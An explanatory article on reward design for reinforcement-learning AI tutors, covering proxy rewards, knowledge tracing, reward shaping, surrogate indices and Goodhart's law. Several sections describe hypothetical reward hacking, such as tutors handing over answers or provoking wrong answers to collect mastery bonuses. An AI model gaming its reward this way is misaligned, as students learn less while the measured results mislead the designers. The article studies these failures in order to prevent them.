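# Designing rewards for AI tutors when learning is the goal

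## Why learning is hard to use as a reward

An AI tutor is a program that teaches students one to one. It picks exercises, asks questions, offers hints and comments on answers. The older kind, the intelligent tutoring system, works from a stock of prepared problems. The newer kind holds a conversation with the student using a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. Both kinds must repeatedly decide what to do next. Designers can write the rule for those decisions by hand, or they can let the program find one by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. As early as 1962, Richard Smallwood's dissertation, *A Decision Structure for Teaching Machines*, used the mathematics of sequential decisions to adapt a machine's lessons to the student.

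Training a tutor by trial and error requires a score. That score should be the lasting gain in what the learner can understand and do without help, which is the true reward. Nobody can measure this gain during the lesson, so designers reward something measurable instead, called a proxy reward. Most of the difficulty in training tutors comes from the gap between the two.

### The tutor as a learning agent

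In reinforcement learning an agent acts in an environment and receives numbers in return. Here the agent is the tutor and the environment is the student. At each step the situation has a state, the agent takes an action, and a reward may follow, which is a single number. The rule by which the tutor chooses its next action is its policy. An episode is one complete run that ends in a score, such as a tutoring dialogue or a course module. The return adds up the rewards of the episode:

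$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

where r_t is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and γ, the discount factor, is a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training means running many episodes and shifting the policy towards the actions that led to high returns.

In *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, Bassen, Balaji and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to choose each learner's next activity from twelve in an online linear algebra course. The state was a list of 30 numbers: the learner's results on six pre-test problems, a flag for each activity already done, and a grade for each. The action was to assign an activity the learner had not yet been given, or to stop and give the post-test. An episode was one learner's whole path through the course. Its total reward was 1, plus 1 for every problem the learner got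 wrong on the pre-test and right on the post-test, minus 0.2 for every activity assigned.

A learner who did five activities and improved on three problems earned the tutor a reward of 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, the same as a learner who did ten activities and improved on four (1 + 4 − 2 = 3). Because each activity subtracts 0.2, an extra one lowers the expected reward unless it adds at least a fifth of a problem to the expected improvement. Whether 0.2 is the right amount to subtract is a judgement about teaching, which the designers had to make before the algorithm could learn anything.

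### What the tutor cannot see

An AI tutor is meant to change what a student knows, but it can't observe that knowledge directly, as a chess program can observe the board. It has to infer it from the student's answers, timings and typed sentences. The same correct answer can come from a student who understands the method or from one who copied the pattern of the previous exercise.

The usual mathematical description of this situation is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It contains a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything from the past that still matters. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives an observation, such as a right or wrong answer, whose probability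 depends on the state, rather than the state itself. The best the agent can do is act on a belief, which is a probability for each possible state given everything it has observed so far.

In the LLM version in *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026), an episode is a dialogue of at most 22 turns about one mathematics problem. The state includes the student's prior knowledge and misconceptions, but the tutor sees only the problem and the conversation. The tutor therefore has to find out what the student knows as well as teach. A question that teaches nothing may still be the best move, because the reply shows which explanation to give next. That question would earn no reward if the tutor were rewarded only for immediate learning.

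A second problem is that the reward in tutoring depends on the student's hidden state, so it can't be observed directly. In a textbook POMDP, the state is hidden but the agent still receives its rewards. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (Tio, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026) gives its tutor a reward of +10 when the student masters the final topic of a curriculum. During training, this reward can be assigned exactly because the student is a short program that stores its mastery as a variable, but a human student has no such variable to look up.

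### Sparse, delayed and noisy

*Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning based AI tutor for Socratic Interdisciplinary Instruction* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a tutor's true reward, cognitive growth, as "sparse, delayed, and noisy". These are three separate problems, and solving one may not solve the others. The paper's own method builds the reward in layers.

A sparse reward is given at only a few steps. Suppose a tutor makes 300 choices of exercise, hint and explanation during a course module, and the student then takes one test and scores 70%. Perhaps 40 of those choices helped, ten did harm and the rest made no difference, but the score doesn't show which. Working out which actions deserve the credit is called the credit assignment problem. Adding a reward at every step does not necessarily solve it. Tio and colleagues give their tutor 10 when the student reaches mastery and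 subtract 0.1 for every step before that, within a budget of 100 steps. A student who reaches mastery at step 60 therefore yields a return of 10 − 5.9 = 4.1, and one who never does yields −10. Because the deduction is the same whichever topic the tutor picks, it encourages speed but doesn't help identify which topics were good choices.

*HOPE* (Gao, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2023) contrasts a student with a mouse in a maze. The mouse gets nothing of importance until it reaches the food, but a student learns something at individual steps, so rewards exist along the way but aren't measured. In the paper's classroom data, from 1,307 students over seven semesters, each student took a pre-test, worked through ten problems with the tutor and took a post-test. The algorithm received a single reward figure at the end, covering all ten problems.

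Sparse rewards would matter less if data were plentiful. Sanz Ausin, Azizsoltani and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pedagogical Policy Induction*, note that a deep Q-network, the algorithm that learned to play Atari games, needs hundreds of millions of interactions to find a good policy. They had records from fewer than 800 students. Their tutor only chose whether to show the next problem as a worked example or have the student solve it, but even twenty such choices allow about a million possible sequences.

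A delayed reward arrives long after the actions that caused it. This is a different matter from sparseness: a test five minutes after the lesson is sparse but hardly delayed, while a separate recall check on each of 200 words a month later is delayed but not very sparse. Nioche, Murena and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Artificial Teachers by Considering How People Learn and Forget*, who built a vocabulary tutor, point out that the goal is rarely to maximise knowledge at the moment of learning. It is knowledge at some later date, such as an exam. One of their memory models shows what is at stake. The probability of recalling a word is

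$$p = e^{-\alpha(1-\beta)^{n-1}\Delta t}$$

where n is the number of times the student has seen the word, Δt is the time since the last showing, α is the initial rate of forgetting and β is the fraction by which each further showing cuts that rate. Take α = 0.3 per day and β = 0.5 (illustrative values). Just after a showing Δt is zero, and recall is certain whether the student has seen the word once or three times. A week later the model gives 12% for the word seen once and 59% for the word seen three times. A quiz at the end of the lesson would have scored the two words the same.

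Waiting for the later test creates its own problems. If each round of retention tests takes four weeks, the designers can revise the policy only about nine times in a 36-week school year. During those four weeks, the student's other lessons, other teachers and textbook also affect the result. Even a discount factor close to 1 can remove most of a delayed reward's value. With γ = 0.99, a reward 300 steps away keeps about 5% of its value. Nioche and colleagues set the reward to zero at every step but the last. They could not use the real final test for planning because its result did not exist yet, so they used a proxy, the number of words whose predicted recall passed a threshold.

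Test scores are also noisy, meaning that they contain random error. Suppose a student can solve 60% of the problems of some type and takes a test of ten. One time in three she will score 4 or lower, or 8 or higher, just because of which ten problems were chosen. Guesses, careless slips and a bad night's sleep add more error. Bassen and colleagues designed their reward to guard against some of this. A problem that a learner got right before the course and wrong after it counts as zero, so a lucky guess on the pre-test or a slip on the post-test doesn't count against the tutor. But lucky guesses on the post-test can still raise the reward. If a learner knows none of the six problems, learns nothing and guesses right one time in five, the tutor will still receive 6 × 0.8 × 0.2, or nearly one point, on average.

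The standard way to reduce noise is to repeat the measurement, but a human student would learn from repeated attempts at the same problem. Macina and colleagues test a simulated student, another language model, which attempts the same problem sixteen times and starts afresh each time. Even sixteen attempts leave a standard error of about 0.125 on a solve rate near one half.

### The price of noise in students

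Noise sets a minimum size for any honest comparison of two tutors. With equal groups and a measured outcome such as a test score, the number of students each group needs is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{d^2}$$

Here d is the true difference between the tutors, measured in standard deviations of the score, α is the accepted risk of a false alarm, and 1 − β is the power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. (These are different from the α and β of the memory model.) For the usual α of 5% and power of 80%, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84.

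Suppose one tutor is better than another by 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 56th percentile. Detecting that difference would take n = 2 × 2.80² / 0.15² ≈ 700 students per arm, or 1,400 in all.

Many tutoring experiments are far smaller. *Adaptive Scaffolding for Cognitive Engagement in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2026) compared 36 students in a control group with 35 whose tutor adapted its help to them, and reported mean learning gains of 0.34 and 0.50, roughly 0.6 standard deviations apart. By the formula, a simple comparison of two groups of 35 has 80% power only for differences of about 0.67 standard deviations or more, and about a one in ten chance of detecting a difference of 0.15. Experiments of this size can find large effects, but a null result from one of them is very weak evidence about small effects.

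An unreliable test increases the number of students needed. If only 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between students, and the 0.15 is measured against that real variation, the requirement rises from 700 to about 1,000 per arm. These figures are for comparing two finished tutors, but a learning algorithm has to tell good individual decisions from bad ones. Suppose the advantage of 0.15 comes from ten decisions that contribute equally, 0.015 each. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect size, so isolating one decision takes a hundred times the original 700 students, or about 70,000 per arm. Real algorithms need fewer than this rough calculation implies because they pool information across decisions, but it helps explain why so few designers train a policy on live test scores.

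### Scoring the gain

When a pre-test and a post-test do exist, someone still has to turn them into one number. Plain subtraction is unfair to strong students, who have little room to improve. The normalised learning gain, which Macina and colleagues credit to Hake's work of 1998, divides the improvement by the improvement that was still possible:

$$g = \frac{\text{post} - \text{pre}}{1 - \text{pre}}$$

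with both scores on a scale from 0 to 1. A student who goes from 0.40 to 0.70 has closed half the gap: 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5. So has a student who goes from 0.80 to 0.90.

The division magnifies noise near the top of the scale. On a ten-question test, a student who moves from 9 right to 10 has a gain of 1.0, the maximum, and one lucky guess can produce it. The same guess gives a student who started at 2 a gain of 0.125. The division magnifies losses too, so a drop from 9 to 8 gives −1.0. Macina and colleagues deal with the losses by dividing only when the gain is positive, and they discard problems that their simulated student almost always or almost never solves.

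Other formulas go by the same name. *A Generalized Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Modeling Heterogeneous Student Pedagogical Strategies* (2024), which used logs from 2,716 students, divides the gain by the square root of (1 − pre). The student who went from 0.40 to 0.70 then scores 0.39, and the one who went from 0.80 to 0.90 scores 0.22, so a tutor trained on this formula receives more reward for the weaker student's improvement. Even a small change to the formula can therefore affect which students a policy serves.

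### Estimating mastery between tests

Designers who cannot wait for a test can estimate a student's knowledge after each answer. The classic method is Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), which Corbett and Anderson introduced in the 1990s. BKT assumes that a student either has or has not mastered each skill, and the tutor tracks the probability P(L) that she has. This estimate is a simple example of the belief in a POMDP. BKT needs four numbers (*pyBKT*, 2021): the initial P(L), the slip probability S (a wrong answer despite mastery), the guess probability G (a right answer without mastery), and the learning rate T (the chance that a student who lacks the skill acquires it at one practice opportunity).

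Each answer triggers two calculations. Bayes' rule revises the estimate in the light of the answer. After a correct one,

$$P(L \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{P(L)(1-S)}{P(L)(1-S) + (1-P(L))\,G}$$

and after a wrong one the same rule applies, with S in place of 1 − S and 1 − G in place of G. The second calculation adds the chance that the student learned something from the exercise:

$$P(L_{\text{next}}) = P(L \mid \text{answer}) + (1 - P(L \mid \text{answer}))\,T$$

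If the prior is 0.40, slip is 0.10, guess is 0.20 and the learning rate is 0.15, then after a correct answer the first calculation gives 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 ≈ 0.79. After a wrong answer, the first would give about 0.08 and the second about 0.22.

A second correct answer raises the estimate from 0.79 to just over 0.95, a common threshold for declaring a skill mastered and moving on. A student who lacks the skill and learns nothing from the practice will guess right twice in a row one time in 25. The threshold's reliability also depends on how accurate the four numbers are. *BEAGLE* (2026), which uses BKT inside a simulated student, starts from 0.10 with a slip of 0.05, a guess of 0.20 and a learning rate of 0.25. With those values, it takes three correct answers in a row to pass 0.95.

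The estimate has worse problems as a reward than luck. The learning rate gives every exercise the same chance of teaching the skill, however well or badly the tutor explained it. *Sparse Binary Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing* (2025) notes that in the standard model, students never lose mastery of a skill, and mastering one skill has no bearing on any other. A tutor rewarded for increases in P(L) has no incentive to schedule reviews, because the model assumes students never forget. Some versions, including *StanBKT* (2026), fix this by adding a forgetting probability, but the reward still depends on a model's estimate of what the student knows.

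### What designers reward instead

The proxies in use fall into six families. All are vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a policy gets a high proxy reward without achieving what the proxy stands for.

| Proxy | What earns the reward | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Practice success | Correct answers during the lesson | Whether the student could repeat them alone, or next month |
| Engagement | Time on task, exercises completed, return visits | Whether the activity taught anything |
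| Satisfaction | Ratings from students, or from people comparing replies | The value of help that feels slow or demanding |
| Mastery estimate | A rise in a figure such as P(L) | Whatever the model omits, such as forgetting in standard BKT |
| Simulated post-test | Better answers from a program that plays the student | How people differ from the program |
| Judged teaching quality | A good score for the tutor's moves from an LLM or a human judge | Whether the student learned |

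Practice success is the most tempting of these and perhaps the easiest to get wrong. Sanz Ausin and colleagues give the example of hints, which might improve a student's immediate performance but reduce how much she learns overall. Satisfaction has a similar flaw. Language models often get their final training from ratings of single replies. Macina and colleagues argue that such ratings penalise a tutor for withholding an answer or asking a question that proves useful only several turns later.

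Engagement on real platforms does not always raise mastery. *MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) found that students were active without their mastery rising in 26.5% of 16.2 million interactions on Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese learning site, and in 3.1% of 5.1 million in XES3G5M, a dataset from a Chinese mathematics platform. The wide gap suggests that the rate depends heavily on the platform or on how mastery is measured, so neither figure is a good general estimate. An exercise that produces no gain can also still be useful, since practice on familiar material can keep students from forgetting it.

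The last two families are the usual choice for LLM tutors, and their weaknesses are nearly opposite. *PEARL* (2026) has a judge model score whole dialogues on eight criteria, including accuracy, avoiding answer leakage, Socratic guidance (teaching by questions) and emotional support. A tutor could do well on all eight with a student who learned nothing. The simulated post-test does measure a result, but the student that Macina and colleagues use is a frozen language model with no memory outside the conversation. The test can therefore show that a dialogue helped with the next problem, but not whether a student would remember the material a month later.

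## Theory: turning a late reward into early ones

Designers have two ways to give a tutor something to learn from before the final test. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards, but the test still determines which policy is best. A surrogate replaces the test with an early measurement used to predict the later outcome. Both methods have mathematical guarantees, but a tutor can easily break the conditions those guarantees depend on.

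### How credit travels backwards

Many algorithms handle credit assignment by keeping a value Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. This is the estimated return from taking that action and choosing well afterwards. Q-learning, one of the simplest of these algorithms, corrects the estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

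Here s′ is the next state and α is now the step size, the fraction of the error that the algorithm corrects in each update. Suppose every value starts at zero and only the last step pays a reward. In the first episode only the last step's value changes, because every earlier step leads to a state whose value is still zero. In the second episode the value of the step before it can change, if the tutor passes through the same state again. Credit moves back one step per episode, so it takes about 300 episodes to reach a choice made 300 steps before the test. In practice it takes far more, because two students rarely pass through the same states.

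Sanz Ausin, Azizsoltani and colleagues (2021), in *InferNet for Delayed Reinforcement Tasks*, ran Q-learning on a grid of 14 by 7 squares, where five squares paid +1 and four paid −1. With each reward paid on the spot, the algorithm learned the route. When the researchers withheld the rewards and paid their sum at the end, it did no better than an agent moving at random. TD(λ), a method that carries a reward back over many steps at once, coped better with the late payment but still fell short of the agent with immediate rewards. (The paper's own remedy is a neural network that learns to divide the late reward among the steps.)

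Part of the trouble is probably that the final square doesn't record which rewards the agent collected on the way, so the same last step earns a high total in one episode and a low one in the next. A tutor will have the same problem if its state leaves out what the student learned three weeks ago.

### What discounting does to a distant test

Discounting weakens the late signal further. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away is multiplied by 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007, so a test worth 10 points adds less than 0.07 to the value of a choice made 500 steps earlier. An immediate bonus of 0.1 for a correct answer is larger than that, so a policy that gave up all 10 test points for that one bonus would have the higher return.

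If the test is the only reward and all episodes have the same length, discounting multiplies every policy's return by the same factor, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. But it shrinks the differences that the algorithm has to detect. An early choice that adds a full point to the final score changes the discounted return by 0.007, which estimation error can easily hide. If episodes differ in length, discounting can also change the ranking, because it reduces a positive final reward less in a shorter episode.

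A designer can move γ closer to 1. At 0.999, the same test keeps 61% of its value, and at 1 it keeps all of it. But this makes the estimated value of each choice noisier, because it gives nearly full weight to everything that happens later, including lucky guesses and bad days. The discount applies per tutor decision rather than per day, so four weeks in which the tutor does nothing need not shrink the reward, while an LLM tutor that makes 500 short replies before the test loses nearly all of it at 0.99.

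### Potential-based shaping

The obvious remedy is to pay the tutor something along the way, but a badly chosen bonus can become a goal of its own. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed a form of bonus that avoids this. As Wiewiora (2003) explains in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state looks. Moving from s to s′ then earns, on top of the ordinary reward,

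$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential is like height on a landscape. Without discounting, the tutor gains exactly as much reward for climbing a hill as it loses for coming down, so it gains nothing by walking in circles.

The proof consists of adding up the bonuses over an episode. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, discounted once, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and the same thing happens at every later step until only the two ends remain:

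$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^{T+1}\,\Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_0)$$

This is a telescoping sum. The starting potential Φ(s₀) is set before the tutor acts, so it is the same for every policy. If the potential of the final state is zero, shaping therefore lowers every policy's return by exactly Φ(s₀). The policies keep the same ranking, so the best policy before shaping is still the best afterwards.

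For the argument to hold, the bonus must use the same γ as the return, or the terms won't cancel. The potential must also depend only on the state, which rules out a flat bonus for asking a question. For a tutor, the state must be either its belief about the student or the record of the lesson so far. A mastery estimate meets this second condition because the tutor computes it from past answers.

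The condition designers most easily miss is that the potential must be zero when an episode ends. In a task that never ends, the leftover term γ^(T+1)Φ(s_(T+1)) shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. A tutoring dialogue does end, and no later step cancels the last bonus, so it stays in the total. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and the other 100, but the designer has assigned them potentials of 1,000 and 10. Without discounting, and with a starting potential of zero, the totals become 1,000 for the worse ending and 110 for the better one. Setting both final potentials to zero restores the right order.

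Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the same rule applies when the trainer cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps. This matters for LLM tutors because their training dialogues often have a maximum length. If the potential is still high at the cut-off, the tutor earns a reward for ending in a state that looks promising.

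Müller and Kudenko also point out that only potential-based bonuses are sure to preserve the best policies in every possible task. A designer who knows the particular task has more freedom, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies. Subtracting a constant for every step is not guaranteed to preserve them when episodes vary in length. The 0.1 per step that Tio and colleagues subtract is therefore part of their tutor's goal and not just an aid to learning.

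### Estimated mastery as the potential

Suppose the potential is the tutor's mastery estimate for a single skill, and over three steps the estimate goes 0.4, 0.7, 0.4, 0.7. A simple bonus that pays for every rise and ignores the falls gives 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Without discounting, the potential-based version gives 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.3, as if the estimate had risen once and stayed up. Two other students help to show the difference:

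| Mastery estimate | Bonus for every rise | Potential-based, final potential left in place | Potential-based, final potential set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.7, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| 0.4, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

The simple bonus gives the tutor more reward for a student who forgets and relearns than for one who climbs steadily to 0.9. Ten rounds of forgetting and relearning would give the tutor a bonus of 3.0.

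A tutor trained on this bonus could raise its score even if the student forgets nothing, by adding an exercise that the student is likely to get wrong. With the four numbers from the first Bayesian knowledge tracing example, a right answer, a wrong one and another right one move the estimate from 0.40 to 0.79, down to 0.42 and back up to 0.80. The two rises give a total bonus of 0.77. Three right answers in a row take the estimate to 0.99 but give a bonus of only 0.59.

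The reward in the third column of the table stops the cycling, but it still gives the tutor more reward for ending on a high estimate. Leaving the final potential in place therefore adds the mastery estimate to the tutor's goal. That may be a sensible proxy reward, but the guarantee no longer applies. With the final potential set to zero, the tutor gets −0.4 for each of the three students, and only the result of the real test can make its reward differ between them.

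Bonuses that add up to the same total can still help because they arrive early. An explanation that lifts the estimate from 0.4 to 0.7 earns 0.3 immediately, so the algorithm can learn before the test that the explanation was probably a good move. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* describes this as a form of credit assignment. If the potential is close to the true value of each state, it spreads the late reward over the steps, and the algorithm can work with a much smaller discount factor.

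### Where the guarantee runs out

Shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policy for the reward the designer started with, but that reward may be the wrong one. If the final test repeats the practice problems ten minutes later, the best policy is to drill those problems, with or without shaping. A more accurate mastery model won't fix this, because the potential computed from it cancels out of the total reward.

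The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the tutor will find the best policy with the data available. Wiewiora proved that, for Q-learning and similar algorithms, shaping has the same effect as adding the potentials to the starting values of Q. The potential is therefore a first guess at Q. Enough experience corrects a bad guess, but a tutor trained on a few hundred students may end up with a policy that still depends heavily on it. For example, if the mastery model ignores forgetting, the first guess will undervalue review, and there may be too little data to correct it.

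Even an ideal potential doesn't ensure fast learning. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid and used each square's true value as the potential, which is the best guidance a potential can give. When the starting values of Q were all 1 or all −1, the agent hadn't settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. A tutor making 20 decisions for each of 800 students would have only 16,000 steps to learn from, in a far less orderly environment.

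Discounting causes a smaller problem. With γ = 0.99, raising a student's estimated mastery from 0.900 to 0.905 earns 0.99 × 0.905 − 0.900 ≈ −0.004, so a small improvement is penalized. These penalties cancel in the total, as the other early rewards do, but early in training they can lead the algorithm to avoid useful practice near mastery.

Some training methods get no benefit from potential-based shaping. If an algorithm compares only the total scores of whole dialogues that start from the same student and problem, shaping changes every total by the same amount, so their comparison doesn't change. The algorithm must use the rewards at each step to benefit from the bonuses.

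### Predicting the late outcome from early ones

Shaping still requires the final reward to arrive. If that reward depends on next year's exam, designers who don't want to wait have to predict the result. Economists and medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because they too need to judge a treatment before its final outcome is known. For example, a cancer trial may measure tumour size because survival takes years to observe.

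Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction. Their method needs two sets of data. In the first, an experiment, researchers know who received the treatment and what the early measurements were, but not the late outcome. In the second, often an older set of records, they know the early measurements and the late outcome but not the treatment. They use the older records to estimate the surrogate index,

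$$\mu(s,x) = E\,[\,Y \mid S=s,\; X=x\,]$$

where Y is the late outcome, S is now the set of early measurements and X is what they knew about each person beforehand. They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and compare the average in the treated group with the average in the control group.

Suppose last year's records show that each extra point on an unaided quiz at the end of a lesson is associated with 0.5 more points on the exam, and each extra point of practice success with 0.1 more (illustrative values). A new tutor raises quiz scores by 4 points and practice success by 10. The predicted gain on the exam is 0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 3 points. The weights come from the records, so nobody has to guess how much a quiz point matters compared with a practice point. A designer could use this predicted score as the tutor's reward at the end of each lesson, and use shaping to spread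 it over the steps within the lesson.

The prediction is right on average if three conditions hold. The first is that chance decides who gets the treatment, or that the researchers can adjust for whatever did. The second, which they call comparability, is that the early measurements predict the late outcome in the same way in both sets of data. The third is surrogacy, which the statistician Ross Prentice formulated in 1989:

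$$W \perp Y \mid S, X$$

W is the treatment, here the choice of tutor, and ⊥ means "is independent of". Among students with the same background and the same early measurements, knowing which tutor they had must not help predict how they will do on the exam. Roughly, the tutor may affect the exam result only through what the designers measured.

### How giving answers breaks the prediction

In solution handover, the tutor gives the student the answer or leaves only a trivial step to do. The student gets more practice problems right but learns little or nothing. If two students both got 90% of their practice problems right, but one got the answers from the tutor, we should expect that student to do worse on the exam. Knowing which tutor a student had then helps predict the exam score even when we already know the practice score, which violates surrogacy. Comparability also fails if the older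 records come from tutors that made students do the work.

Athey and colleagues discuss a close parallel from advertising. When adverts are informative, people who click on them are more likely to buy, so clicks predict sales. A clickbait advert gets clicks without creating interest in the product, so a prediction based on clicks alone would be too high. Adding a second measurement, such as time spent on the seller's site, reduces the error. For the same reason, they suggest using several tests as a partial defence against teaching to the test.

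The earlier example shows how much a second measurement can help. Suppose a tutor raises practice success by 20 points by handing over solutions, and the unaided quiz score doesn't change. The index predicts an exam gain of 20 × 0.1 = 2 points, though the true gain is zero. If practice success had been the only surrogate, its weight would have been larger, perhaps 0.4, because it would also have stood in for the missing quiz, and the predicted gain would have been 8 points. Including the quiz removes most of the error in this case, but a tutor could still earn some reward by giving answers away.

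Surrogacy can fail even if the tutor affects the exam only through the measured quantities. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) shows that an unmeasured factor that affects both the surrogate and the outcome is enough to cause this. Motivation could be such a factor. If a generous tutor makes practice easier, an unmotivated student with that tutor can reach the same practice score as a motivated student with a stricter one. Of two students with equal scores, the one with the generous tutor is probably less motivated and so likely to do worse on the exam.

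### How well the index works

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a Californian job-training programme for people on welfare. The late outcome was average employment over nine years. They set aside the later results from one county, Riverside, and predicted them using records from three other places. The Riverside experiment had shown a true gain of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. The gain over the first six quarters alone was 11.7 points, because the benefit later faded. The index built from those six quarters gave an estimate of 6.1 points. With only one quarter of data it gave 1.1, so a surrogate measured too early can badly understate the long-term effect.

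The Riverside data included the late outcome, so the researchers could also test surrogacy directly. They predicted the outcome from the early measurements and the treatment together, and checked whether the treatment still made a difference. The treatment still accounted for 5.2 points when they used measurements from a single quarter, but only 0.4 when they used six quarters, which was indistinguishable from zero. Comparability had weaker support, because the test found a small but statistically clear difference between Riverside and the other places.

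This is a favourable case for surrogates because employment in the first six quarters is part of average employment over nine years, so the two are nearly the same kind of thing. For a tutor, the equivalent would be using a series of unaided tests over the first few weeks to predict an unaided test months later. Practice success with hints available is much less like the outcome the designer wants to predict.

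When the treatment and the late outcome are in separate datasets, as in the usual application, no amount of data can show whether the conditions hold. For the job-training programme, Athey and colleagues dropped the surrogacy assumption and used only the fact that employment is a yes-or-no outcome. They found that the true effect could lie anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points, so the programme could have lowered or raised employment. Assumptions about how badly surrogacy fails can narrow such a range. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach*, Fan, Manzanares and colleagues (2026) show how to correct the estimate if the remaining link between the treatment and the late outcome, after accounting for the surrogates, is known. They also show how to find the range of possible effects if that link is unknown.

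Tutor designers would therefore need some studies that record the tutor's policy, the early measurements and a late unaided test for the same students. Athey and colleagues propose building a public library of surrogate indices that have matched late outcomes in several experiments.

### Learning from past experiments

With enough past experiments, one can choose a proxy by its record. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, did this with 307 randomised tests of changes to an online recommendation system. They asked how closely the measured effect on a proxy follows the true effect on the long-term outcome from one experiment to the next. For a single proxy, the answer is

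$$\text{quality} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}/\sigma^2_{\text{effect}}}}$$

where ρ is the correlation between true effects on the proxy and true effects on the long-term outcome, σ²_noise is the variance of the measurement error in one experiment, and σ²_effect is how much the true effect on the proxy varies between experiments. The noise shrinks as experiments get larger, so the best proxy depends on the size of the experiment.

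In an invented example, an unaided quiz a week after the lesson has ρ = 0.8 and practice success has ρ = 0.4. In a trial with 100 students, the noise ratio is 8 for the quiz and 0.25 for practice success, so the quiz has a quality of 0.8/√9 = 0.27 and practice success 0.4/√1.25 = 0.36. With 10,000 students, both noise ratios fall to a hundredth of those values, and the qualities become 0.77 for the quiz and 0.40 for practice success. In a small trial, the proxy less closely related to lasting learning can therefore have the higher quality because it is less noisy.

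Past experiments can also make a proxy look better than it is. If chance puts stronger students in one group, that group will do better in practice and on the final exam, even if the tutor has no effect. This shared error makes the two measured effects correlated. Tripuraneni and colleagues found correlations of around 0.6 in the errors of many of their proxies, and used a statistical model to separate the errors from the true effects.

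The paper's best weighted combination of three proxies reached a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single proxy. If effects are normally distributed around zero, as the paper assumes, a quality of 0.30 means that the proxy and the true long-term effect point in the same direction about 60% of the time. Each experiment had at least around 100,000 users in the treated group, while tutoring experiments with 35 students per group have far less data.

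Two newer papers suggest using evidence from multiple experiments to judge how far to trust a proxy. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) keeps the long-term outcome in the decision even when it is noisy. It gives the proxy more weight the more closely the true effects on it have tracked those on the long-term outcome in past experiments. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) treats the surrogate index itself as a candidate surrogate and checks across many trials whether effects on the index predict effects on the real outcome, before anyone relies on it in a new trial.

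These methods still assume that the next experiment will resemble the earlier ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues state this assumption and consider it reasonable for a company that keeps testing changes to the same product, but it is riskier for a tutor that learns by trial and error. If none of the tutors in thirty past trials ever gave away an answer, practice success could look like an excellent proxy in all thirty, and nothing in the data would show that it could fail for a tutor that does give away answers.

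## Theory: why a good proxy fails when it is optimised

When designers train a tutor to raise a proxy for learning, the proxy can stop predicting learning. This is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone tries to use it for control. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later.

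### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. These mechanisms often occur together but need different remedies.

Regressional failure comes from random error. If designers test ten tutors and keep the one with the highest average score, they have selected partly for good teaching and partly for luck, so the winner will usually do worse when they test it again. This is the mildest of the four kinds of failure. The essay *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* doubts that Goodhart's original law was about it.

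Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes the measure outside its observed range. Suppose that in past lessons the tutor asked between 2 and 8 questions, and that the true gain in test points followed an invented formula, q(20 − q)/10, where q is the number of questions. Lessons with 2 questions gained 3.6 points and lessons with 8 gained 9.6, so a designer might conclude that each extra question is worth about a point. A tutor rewarded for each question could end up asking 20. At that rate, the designer would expect a gain of 21.6 points, but the true gain is zero because the tutor never explained anything.

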